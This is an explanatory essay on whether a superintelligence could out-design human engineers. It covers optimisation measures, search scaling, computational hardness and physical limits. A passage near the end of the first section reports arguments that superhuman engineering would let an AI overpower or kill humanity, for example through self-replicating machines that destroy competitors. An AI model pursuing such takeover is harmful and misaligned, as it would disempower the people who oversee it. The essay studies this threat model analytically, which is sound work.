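# Superintelligent optimisation of detailed engineering problems compared with human design

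## What is claimed about superintelligent engineering?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists. Much of the dispute over what one could do is about whether it could design machines, materials, organisms and software far beyond anything people have made, within years or months. Every artefact has a great many details, and human engineers have time to think hard about only a few of them. A designer capable of vastly more thought could work on every one, down to each gear, circuit block, software routine or protein. The claim is therefore that a superintelligence would solve these fine-grained engineering problems so much better than people do that the finished artefact would look like the product of a different civilisation.

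Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, give one of the fullest recent statements of this claim in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a chapter of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would quickly work out many technologies that would take humanity decades, centuries or millennia. Their main example is molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines and factories built to atomic precision by placing molecules mechanically. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop it, because the task "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and they do not expect the experiments and tests to take very long.

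Other writers make stronger or weaker versions of the claim. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after they start inventing. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a milder forecast, in which AI that can substitute for human researchers drives a century of technological progress in a decade. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues are more cautious still in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report. They think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, but that even a superintelligence might not be able to rearrange matter at will with nanobots.

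### How a search for a design works

One example is an aluminium bracket, a plain bar that sticks out 200 millimetres from a wall and must carry 500 newtons at its tip, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram load. The objective is to make the bar as light as possible, under the constraint that the stress in the metal stays below 150 megapascals (MPa), which leaves a margin before the bar bends permanently.

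The design space is the set of all designs that a search could consider. If only rectangular bars are allowed, the engineer chooses two numbers, the width and the depth. If holes are also allowed, and the side of the bar is divided into 200 small squares that are each either metal or empty, there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible brackets, although most of them would not be in one piece.

An evaluator is the test, simulation, measurement or person that scores a candidate design. For the plain bar, it can be a textbook formula for the greatest bending stress, 6FL/(bd²), where F is the load, L the length, b the width and d the depth. Suppose the current bracket is 30 mm wide and 12 mm deep, and the engineer proposes three alternatives and scores them all.

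| Width × depth | Mass | Stress | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 12 mm (current) | 194 g | 139 MPa | yes |
| 30 × 10 mm | 162 g | 200 MPa | no |
| 20 × 15 mm | 162 g | 133 MPa | yes |
| 10 × 21 mm | 113 g | 136 MPa | yes |

The engineer selects the last bar, which is 42% lighter than the current one, and proposes new candidates close to it. That is one round of propose, score and select. A person with a sketchpad repeats this same loop a few times a day, and a computer program repeats it millions of times.

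A few rounds later the search might arrive at a blade 2 mm wide and 48 mm deep. It weighs 52 grams and, by the formula, its stress is 130 MPa, so it easily beats the other designs. On a real wall it would twist sideways and fold under the load, because the formula covers bending but not buckling. More search helps only to the extent that the evaluator accurately measures the performance that matters.

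Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, used a Toyota Corolla to describe engineering as optimisation. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements would make a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that did would serve a driver worse than the Corolla, but a tiny fraction would be faster, safer and more economical, so the Corolla is optimised but not optimal. He proposed measuring a designer's optimisation power by how small a share of all possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, usually expressed in bits. He treated intelligence as optimisation power relative to the time and materials used. In these terms, the claim is that a superintelligence could reach outcomes in a far smaller share of the possibilities than human engineers can, with little time and material.

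### What a superintelligence would add to a design team

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence might take, each of which would change a design team in a different way.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom estimated that at 10,000 times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Its ideas would be ones that humans could also reach, given enough time. It would suit work in which each step depends on the one before, as when an engineer has to finish designing a gearbox before she knows what loads the housing must bear. The outside world would seem extremely slow to it, so Bostrom expected a fast mind to prefer working with digital objects or with very small manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. Sandberg (2018) likewise listed the slowness of large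 actuators among the limits on what faster computation can achieve.

A collective superintelligence consists of a great many smaller intellects. It does best on problems that split into parts that different workers can solve in parallel and check separately. Bostrom's example is spacecraft engineering, where different people work on different components. A large enough collective could assign a separate team to even the smallest component, but it would not always finish sooner. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would.

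Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to picture. Bostrom defined it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", by a margin comparable to the one between people and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He admitted that the concept is murky, since nobody has met an intellect above the human range. It would matter most for problems with many interdependencies and no intermediate results that could be verified in isolation. In engineering, such a system might recognise that a bracket is unnecessary if the frame changes shape, or find a theory of metal fatigue that makes half of the test programme redundant. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) notes that a machine held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

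A real system might combine all three. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy a digital mind together with everything it has learned, run many copies, and pool their experience. Their working standard for superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. That amounts to hundreds of thousands of expert-years of work on one task within a year, which is more than anyone has ever spent on designing a bracket.

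### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than people do, and they explain the figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another chapter of the supplement. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. With one billion as a round number, that is a ratio of ten million. They then suppose that a machine needs a thousand switching operations, one after another, to do the work of a single nerve impulse:

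10⁹ ÷ (10² × 10³) = 10⁴

Bostrom had earlier compared neurons, which peak at about 200 hertz, with a microprocessor running at about 2 gigahertz. This gives the same ratio of ten million, before any allowance for the impulse.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as a lower bound on what physics permits for human-style thinking on 2025 hardware. It does not describe any existing AI system or predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. Their allowance of a thousand operations covers the information that an impulse carries, but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how many operations that computation requires, though they would be surprised if it took a chain of much more than a thousand. The estimate also counts only sequential steps on purpose-built circuitry, so it gives the speed of one mind but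 not the number of transistors that mind would need or what it would cost to run.

If the factor is right, the mind would do about fourteen months of thinking in an hour. It would wait the equivalent of about 1,900 years for a ten-week fatigue test on a metal part.

### Five steps

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides arguments like Cotra's into two claims. The first is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they do all the research on AI. The second is that enough extremely capable AI workers could then build science-fiction technologies within a couple of years, which would mean that a shortage of good workers is the main thing holding technology back. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom had already expressed this second idea by calling human brain power arguably the chief factor limiting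 how fast civilisation develops. Epoch AI considers the first claim quite plausible but complains that hardly anyone has examined the second by working out how hard particular technologies would be to develop.

For engineering, that second part contains at least five separate assertions:

1. Design effort would be abundant.
2. More effort yields better designs.
3. Existing designs leave much headroom, that is, a long distance between the best existing design and the best that physics or mathematics allows.
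4. The new designs would work when built, after little testing.
5. The resulting advantage would be decisive.

The case for abundance rests on trends in computing as well as on the speed of transistors. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for the computation that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product down to tenfold growth a year in effective computation. After ten more years at that rate, ten billion copies of an AI system could run for every one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. Even if spending stops growing, they expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall fourfold a year, so that a job costing a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. They consider all of these rates very uncertain, and they note that more advanced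 systems may each need much more computation, which would reduce the gain.

The claim that more effort improves designs and the claim that designs have room to improve can each be true without the other. A part may be far below its physical limit, but better versions may be so rare among the possible designs that no practical search would find one. Or the search may be excellent, but the part already so close to perfect that another million years of thought would achieve almost nothing. Advocates argue that designs have room to improve mainly by comparing human technology with living things. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that aircraft carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed, and they expect future technology to surpass today's by a similar margin.

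Defenders of superintelligent engineering concede most on the claim about testing. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster, because its members would sometimes have to wait for results. They expect thought to replace much of this waiting, because a clever enough engineer may find the answer in existing data, run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable one, or build a device that works whichever of her ten best guesses is true. The 52-gram blade is an example of what can go wrong with this approach. A better reasoner would have remembered buckling, but it is unclear how many similar effects nobody has yet written down.

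An advantage is decisive when rivals cannot recover from it. Better parts alone would not provide one, since making every bracket 42% lighter would leave the world much as it is. Advocates instead expect it to come from improvements that multiply across a whole economy, or from a single new technology that changes what can be achieved by force. Yudkowsky and Soares describe self-replicating machines that run on sunlight and air, and argue that an AI with a lead of only months in that technology could plausibly destroy every competitor, human or artificial.

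The consequences also differ depending on which of the five assertions is false. If tests stay slow, the new machines arrive later, perhaps late enough for others to catch up or intervene. If there is little room for improvement, they never arrive, however long the designer thinks. If computation is scarce, the designer can work on only a few problems, which might be enough if one of them is the right one. Each assertion can also be true of software but false of drugs or engines.

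Anyone who argues that an AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity has to explain how its thinking would turn into physical power, since people have the factories, the armies and the numbers, and a program in a data centre has none of these. Superhuman engineering would provide that explanation. It would let a system that starts with modest means make weapons or infrastructure that nobody else could match, and it would leave less time for anyone to notice and respond. People disagree about how much the argument depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think an overwhelming technological advantage is probable, but they say humanity would lose even to a superintelligence that lacked one, and the takeover story in their book does not rely on atomically precise manufacturing.

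## How much does a design improve when more effort goes into it?

Almost any part improves with more work, but the claim about superintelligence also depends on how much it improves. A million times more work might halve a bracket's weight or save only a gram. The result depends on how much work a search takes to find rare designs, and on how much better those designs are than common ones.

### Optimisation power in bits

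Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the measure into a formula, which requires a ranking of all possible outcomes from worst to best and some way of counting them:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

An outcome in the top half scores at least 1 bit, one in the top quarter scores at least 2, and each further bit halves the share. Yudkowsky chose a logarithm because real targets are such a small share of the possible outcomes. Someone reshuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

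Suppose the aluminium bracket's width and depth can each be any whole number of millimetres from 10 to 41, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible bars. The bars whose stress stays below 150 MPa rank by mass, lightest first, and all the others rank below them.

| Bar | Mass | Bars at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 12 mm | 194 g | 114 | 3.2 bits |
| 20 × 15 mm | 162 g | 50 | 4.4 bits |
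| 10 × 21 mm | 113 g | 1 (itself) | 10 bits |

An engineer who picked bars blindly would need about a thousand tries to match the third one.

The score depends on the arbitrary choice of 1,024 bars. If the width and depth could go up to 73 mm, there would be 4,096 bars, and all the new ones would be heavier than the winner. The same 113-gram bar would then score 12 bits without being improved. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the figure seems to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems, and he offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

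### What the bits leave out

Stuart Armstrong, who works on the risks of AI, raised a more serious objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). The bits measure how hard it would be to find a solution by chance, but not how good the solution is. Armstrong argued that an AI is nothing to fear if its design is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

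One commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem, not a fault of the measure. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that half of all designs score at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. Another commenter pointed out that bits do not measure difficulty either. A random guess can be as likely to find the missing number in a sum as to find the true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. A pocket calculator can solve the first problem, but nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of the second.

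Several people have since tried to build the value of outcomes into the measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews some of these attempts but doesn't arrive at a satisfactory measure. One attempt replaces the share of outcomes with a share of value. It takes the total benefit expected without any optimisation, counted upwards from the worst outcome, and measures how much of it comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result changes if someone adds an imaginary catastrophe to the list of outcomes, even one that has no chance of happening. John Wentworth's approach converts utility, a numerical score for how desirable an outcome is, into a probability distribution, so that raising expected utility amounts to shortening a description in bits. But each bit then equals one unit of utility, so doubling the scale used to record utility doubles the measured optimisation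 power.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of scale by instead measuring how well the assumption that a system pursues a given goal predicts its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 (about 0.28 bits), and one that always does so scores 0.69 (one bit). The score does not depend on the units used to value the cheese. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from random. Applied to engineering, the measure could show that a designer is choosing designs based on weight, but not how light the brackets are.

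For a design question, it seems best to keep both the number of bits and the performance in ordinary units such as grams. This separates the curve relating the two, which depends on the design space, from the effort each bit takes, which depends on the search.

### How much effort is available

Some of the effort already exists. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported for Bloomberg that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had over 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. At 52 weeks to the year, 30,000 agents running for a week do

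30,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 577 agent-years

of work. An agent-year is not the same as an engineer's year. An agent can run for all 8,760 hours, against about 2,000 for a person in a full-time job, but it also needs supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and was not fully autonomous in any area that the company measured. Nor do 577 agent-years in a week amount to a project 577 years deep. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. The total consists of a great many short pieces.

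A superintelligence would presumably have no such limit. Suppose that there were a million copies of one, each working at ten times human speed:

1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 52 ≈ 192,000 years of work in a week.

That is a modest assumption next to Yudkowsky and Soares's factor of 10,000, which would give 192 million years.

The price of this effort is harder to estimate. gentic.news, a site that covers AI, described a safety research project in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents' work took about 800 hours of computing and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. If every agent-hour cost that much, 30,000 agents would cost about $113 million a week, and the hypothetical million fast copies about $38 billion. A single project is a poor basis for a price, and running a model ten times faster may cost more than ten times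 as much. But Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall fourfold a year, and at that rate the $38 billion would fall to about $37 million in five years. A government or a large company could afford that for an important component, but not for every minor part.

### What a larger sample buys

The simplest way to spend effort is to propose designs at random, score every one, and keep the best. This assumes for now that the scores are accurate, since choosing the best of a set of noisy scores partly selects for lucky errors. The gain then depends on how the scores are distributed. In the table's first kind of design space, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, they follow a bell curve, and the table gives the best design's distance above the average in standard deviations. In the third, they have a power-law tail, so the share of designs scoring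 above x falls as x⁻ᵃ, with a = 3 here.

| Designs tried | Even spread, 0 to 1 | Bell curve | Power law, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.999 | 3.2 | about 10 |
| A million | 0.999999 | 4.9 | about 100 |
| A billion | 0.999999999 | 6.1 | about 1,000 |

If design scores are spread evenly, the first thousand designs bring nearly the whole gain. If the scores follow a bell curve, going from a thousand designs to a million raises the best score by 1.7 standard deviations, and going from a million to a billion raises it by only 1.2. If they follow a power law, the best score among N designs grows as N^(1/a), so every thousandfold increase in designs multiplies it by the same amount, tenfold when a is 3 and about twofold when a is 10. No real quantity can follow a power law for ever, because physics limits how large it can get.

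If one agent-year is enough to propose and score a thousand designs, 577 agent-years yield 577,000 designs and 192,000 agent-years yield 192 million. If design quality follows a bell curve, this 333-fold increase in effort would raise the best design from about 4.8 to about 5.8 standard deviations above the average. If quality instead follows a power law with an exponent of 3, the same increase would make the best design about seven times as good.

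Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the slow growth on a bell curve has a cause deeper than clumsy sampling. The paper is about language models, where a common way to improve an answer is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, stand for how far the results of a selection procedure depart from the original random ones, in units of information. If the scores have tails no fatter than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then the average improvement cannot exceed

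√(2σ² × KL)

and for the best of N the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. For a thousand, a million and a billion tries this gives ceilings of 3.4, 5.1 and 6.3 standard deviations, slightly above the actual figures. The ceiling holds for every method that departs equally far from the starting distribution, and Mroueh notes that a better algorithm cannot raise it. Only fatter tails can. In such a space a designer has to spend four times as many bits to double the improvement, however it comes by them.

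Counting tries can exaggerate the amount of optimisation. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the formula for the divergence keeps growing with the number of tries while the true value never exceeds one bit. The example has only two equally likely results, one better than the other, so a few tries will almost certainly find the better one, and more tries can't improve on it. Comparing designs by how often they win can understate improvement. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the best of n tries beats a single random draw with probability n/(n + 1), which is already 99.9% at a thousand tries. A million tries would therefore look hardly better than a thousand, even if they produced a design ten times as good.

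These figures all assume that the tries are independent, but copies of one AI may produce similar designs. If scores follow a bell curve and any two copies' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the gain from choosing the best design is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32. The best of a million such designs is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the same as the best of ten independent designs. A large population of AI designers would therefore need ways to make its members' designs differ.

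Different parts of engineering probably belong in different columns of the table. The efficiency of a large electric motor cannot exceed 100% and is already above 90%, so it resembles the entries near the end of the first column. The running time of a program may resemble the third column, since a new algorithm is sometimes thousands of times faster than the one it replaces.

### Why directed search does so much better

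No competent engineer designs by picking patterns at random. In a simplified version of the bar divided into 200 squares, each either metal or empty, every square has one correct setting, worth one point regardless of the others. A random pattern scores about 100 points, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the best of a billion random patterns scores about 142. An engineer who starts with any pattern, flips each square in turn and keeps each change that helps will reach the perfect score of 200 after 201 evaluations. That is 200 bits of optimisation power, compared with about 30 for the billion random patterns.

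The engineer succeeds because the problem splits into parts that do not affect one another. Complete independence is rare, but partial independence also helps. If the squares form 20 blocks of ten and interact only within their own block, she can try all 1,024 patterns for each block separately. That takes about 20,000 evaluations, whereas the whole bar has 10⁶⁰ patterns. Splitting a machine into modules with agreed interfaces reduces the search in the same way on a larger scale, but it misses any design that would work better with the modules merged.

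When the variables can change smoothly, a search can also follow the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the score responds to a small change in each variable. For many simulations, a program can calculate all the slopes with only as much computation as a few ordinary runs, whether there are 200 variables or 200 million. Each step then improves the design by changing all the variables at once. However, the search stops when no small change improves the design, and that design may score far below the best one.

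A third way is to learn from earlier designs. After scoring a few thousand brackets, a program can fit a statistical model that predicts the score of a new one, then run the slow test only on candidates the model predicts will score well. Human experience works similarly. If an experienced engineer's typical first sketch scores five standard deviations above the average random design, it would take about 3.5 million random tries, on average, to match it.

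These methods reduce the number of evaluations needed to gain each bit, but they do not change how much a bit improves the design. Human engineers have long used all three, so cutting a billion evaluations to 201 would give a superintelligence no advantage over them. Its advantage would have to come from finding regularities that they have missed, using models that predict better, or searching design spaces whose variables interact too much for a person to split the problem into parts.

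### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates, provided that no method tests the same candidate twice. The theorem seems at first to rule out any general superiority of this kind. With three designs, each either good or bad, there are eight possible sets of scores. A searcher who tests two designs finds a good one in six of the eight cases, whichever two she tests and whether or not she uses the first result to choose the second. The same holds for any finite number of designs and scores.

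The theorem averages over every conceivable scoring rule with equal weight, and almost all of these rules are noise. Under a typical one, moving a single hole in the bracket would change its strength as unpredictably as redesigning the whole bracket. But in real aluminium brackets, small changes in shape mostly cause small changes in stress, distant parts mostly affect each other weakly, and the same few laws apply to every bracket. Yudkowsky takes the theorems to show only that thought would be useless in a universe of maximum disorder.

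The theorem does imply that a search method can beat blind testing only if its assumptions fit the problem. The hypothetical engineer assumed that her 200 squares were independent. If only one exact pattern had scored and all the others had failed equally, no method, including hers, would have been better than guessing. The theorem therefore rules out a designer that excels at every imaginable task, but not one that excels at tasks involving metal, silicon and proteins, provided that it knows or can learn how those materials behave.

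### Hard problems and good answers

Another mathematical objection concerns problems that do have structure. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit each of several cities once and return home by the shortest route. With ten cities there are 181,440 possible tours, and with twenty about 6 × 10¹⁶. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case exactly would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Many engineering tasks are also NP-hard, including placing the blocks of a chip and scheduling a factory.

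A classic exact method for the travelling salesman problem needs roughly twice as much computation for each added city. A machine 10,000 times faster could handle only about 13 more cities in the same time. If all engineering were like this, a superintelligence's speed would hardly improve its products.

The technologist Ramez Naam has used this kind of reasoning to argue against a sudden leap in machine intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes him as saying that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard because the work grows so much faster than the size of the molecule. Gwern says such arguments depend on several assumptions, and he considers each of them doubtful or false. Most useful tasks must be computationally hard, so that even the best agent can solve only slightly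 larger cases than its rivals. Solving slightly larger cases must also bring only slightly greater rewards, and these rewards must not build up over time.

Gwern's first reply is that the theorems are about exact answers in the worst case, which engineers seldom need. He reports that people have solved instances of the travelling salesman problem with up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible one. Programs that test logical formulas, another standard NP-hard task, have handled planning problems with over 400,000 variables and 92.9 million clauses. An engineer can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision works well.

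The second reply is that a small relative advantage can be decisive in a contest. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Gwern quotes, points out that robots would not need to solve hard problems perfectly to defeat humanity. They would only need better rules of thumb than ours. Chess is also a hard problem, and neither humans nor programs play it perfectly. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at about 2882. By the standard formula, the program would win about 94% of single games against him and 99.8% of five-game matches.

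I think this is a sound answer to the claim that hardness makes superhuman design impossible, but the world tour example also weakens the advocates' case. If a human-made program is already within 0.0474% of the best possible route, a superintelligence can shorten the route by at most that much. Gwern replies that a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste. That would make the company rich, but it is a long way from the technology of a different civilisation. The chess comparison applies only to designs that compete directly, such as a missile and a missile defence, and not to something like a bracket, which can be slightly improved without making other brackets fail.

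Some hard problems are hard even to solve approximately. If the distances between cities behave like distances on a map, a fast method can always find a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Most engineering problems are probably closer to the map case. The most important exceptions are likely to be problems where scoring even one candidate takes a huge calculation, such as predicting how electrons behave in a new material.

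### The rising price of a better chip

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) studied the number of transistors on a computer chip, which had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. They found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. These are equivalent numbers of researchers, calculated by dividing the research spending of semiconductor firms and related companies by the wages of highly skilled workers. They found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine, and estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

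An eighteenfold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before, which is a mild form of diminishing returns. If designs were drawn at random and their quality followed a bell curve, finding one at least five standard deviations above average would take about 110 times as many tries as finding one at least four above, and reaching six would take about 290 times as many as reaching five. Chip engineers did so much better partly because they kept changing the set of possible designs, with new materials, new light sources for printing circuits, and new transistor shapes, instead of searching one fixed set for fifty years.

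This trend cannot be extrapolated far to machine effort, because it must break long before the effort runs out. Suppose that an AI supplied 10,000 times the research effort of 2014 for one year, and that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip kept requiring 14% more effort than the last. That would be enough effort for about 48 further doublings, after which a chip would hold hundreds of times as many transistors as it has atoms.

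Bloom and colleagues' figures also combine two kinds of spending. Part of a chip company's research budget pays researchers, and part pays for trial wafers, machines and time on a production line. Cheap AI labour would directly reduce only the first part. If the two parts were equal and neither could replace the other, free AI labour would halve the cost of the next doubling. At the historical rate, that would offset the growth in research effort over about five doublings. The saving would be far larger if better thinking could replace most of the trial wafers. The split also varies greatly between fields. A software routine that a computer can test in a millisecond needs almost no other equipment, while a new way of making chips has to be tested in a factory.

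## How far are existing designs from the physical limits?

Physics and mathematics limit how well a machine can perform, however much effort goes into its design. Scientists have calculated the limit for some technologies, so comparing it with existing designs shows how much room for improvement remains. The table lists five of these technologies, starting with the one closest to its limit.

| Technology | Limit | Best current value | Ratio |
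|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code (signal power needed) | Shannon limit | about 1% above the limit | 1.01 |
| Solar cell with one light-absorbing layer (efficiency) | 33.7% | 29.1% | 1.16 |
| Gas turbine combined with a steam turbine (efficiency) | 85% | about 64% | 1.3 |
| Carbon fibre (strength when pulled) | about 130 GPa | about 8 GPa | 16 |
| Logic switching (energy per operation) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | about 10⁻¹⁶ J | 35,000 |

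An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors caused by noise. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which any code can carry data with as few errors as the user likes. Sending data at a given rate therefore requires a minimum signal power. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed only about 1% more than this minimum. It worked on blocks of ten million bits, which would be far too slow for a phone call. Codes in everyday use need perhaps a fifth more power than the minimum, so even a perfect code could save only that excess.

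William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961 how much sunlight a solar cell with a single light-absorbing layer can convert to electricity. Photons with too little energy pass through, and those with more than enough lose the excess as heat. The best possible material would convert 33.7% of ordinary sunlight, and gallium arsenide cells have reached 29.1%. A cell with two layers can exceed this limit because each layer absorbs a different part of the spectrum. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reported almost 35% for a two-layer cell.

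For heat engines the limit comes from Sadi Carnot, who showed in 1824 that the share of heat an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures between which it runs, measured from absolute zero. Gas enters the hottest turbines at about 1,600 °C, or 1,873 kelvin, and the surroundings are at about 288 kelvin:

1 − 288/1,873 ≈ 85%

The best power stations use the exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine as well, and reach about 64% efficiency. Hotter gas would raise the limit, but the gas is already hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, and only the cooling air flowing through them keeps them from melting.

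A perfect sheet of carbon atoms withstands about 130 gigapascals. The strongest commercial carbon fibre breaks at about 8, because it contains flaws where cracks can start. In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua University made bundles of carbon nanotubes, a few centimetres long, that withstood more than 80. Researchers know what the ideal fibre would look like, but not how to make it by the tonne.

Computing is proportionally the furthest from its physical limit. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A logic gate and its short wires on a modern chip have a capacitance of roughly 0.2 femtofarads, and charging them to 0.7 volts takes about 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

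But a switch that ran at Landauer's limit would be useless, because random heat would flip it constantly. A chip with 10¹⁰ switches, each operating 10⁹ times a second, performs 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days. For the chip to make only one such error in that time, each switch needs an energy barrier of about 58 kT, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That cuts the headroom from a factor of 35,000 to about 400. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer that could run all its steps backwards would in principle erase nothing. So the headroom in computing could be a factor of 400 or far more than 35,000, depending on whether reversible computers are included.

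Limits that can be calculated usually apply to one simple quantity, and engineers have often spent decades trying to approach them. Nobody has worked out the best possible gearbox, drug or operating system. The table may therefore understate how much engineering as a whole could improve.

### Sixty thousand times faster

Ordinary software can be far from a good design. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to keep computers improving once transistors stop shrinking. Their main example is a short program that multiplies two matrices (here, grids of numbers with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns). The first version is a few lines of Python, a language popular because it is easy to write. According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, the final version ran 62,806 times faster.

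Tao Schardl, who co-wrote the paper, helped turn the example into a teaching case at MIT. His lecture slides, *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), separate more of the steps and give a slightly smaller total of 53,292.

| Version | Running time | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | – |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8× |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1× |
| Loops in a different order | 178 s | 6.5× |
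| Compiler's optimisation switched on | 54.6 s | 3.3× |
| Work shared among 18 processor cores | 3.04 s | 18× |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 s | 2.3× |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 s | 1.9× |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8× |

The first two gains come from changing the language. Python normally runs through an interpreter, a program that works out what to do for each statement every time that statement runs, and the innermost statement here runs 69 billion times. Java translates heavily used statements into the processor's own instructions while the program runs, and C translates the whole program before it starts.

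Reordering the loops changes how the program reads memory, but not which multiplications it does. Chen (2025) explains to the same MIT course, in *Software Performance Engineering*, that a processor fetches numbers from memory in blocks of neighbours and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast memory called a cache. The original loops jump down the columns of one matrix and use only one number from each block before moving on. The reordered loops read along the rows, which cuts the share of requests that the cache cannot satisfy from 7.7% to 1.0%. Another order would have made the program almost three times slower than the original C version.

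With its optimisation setting on, the compiler rewrites the code to waste fewer instructions. The eighteenfold gain comes from using all 18 of the machine's cores instead of the one that earlier versions used. Splitting the matrices into blocks small enough to fit in the cache lets each core reuse numbers it has already fetched. Vector instructions perform the same operation on several numbers at once, and a programmer who picks them by hand can arrange the work better than the compiler does.

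The machine could do at most 836 billion arithmetic operations a second. The standard method of multiplying these matrices needs about 137 billion, so it takes at least 0.16 seconds. The Python program took 128,000 times as long as this minimum, and the last version took only 2.4 times as long.

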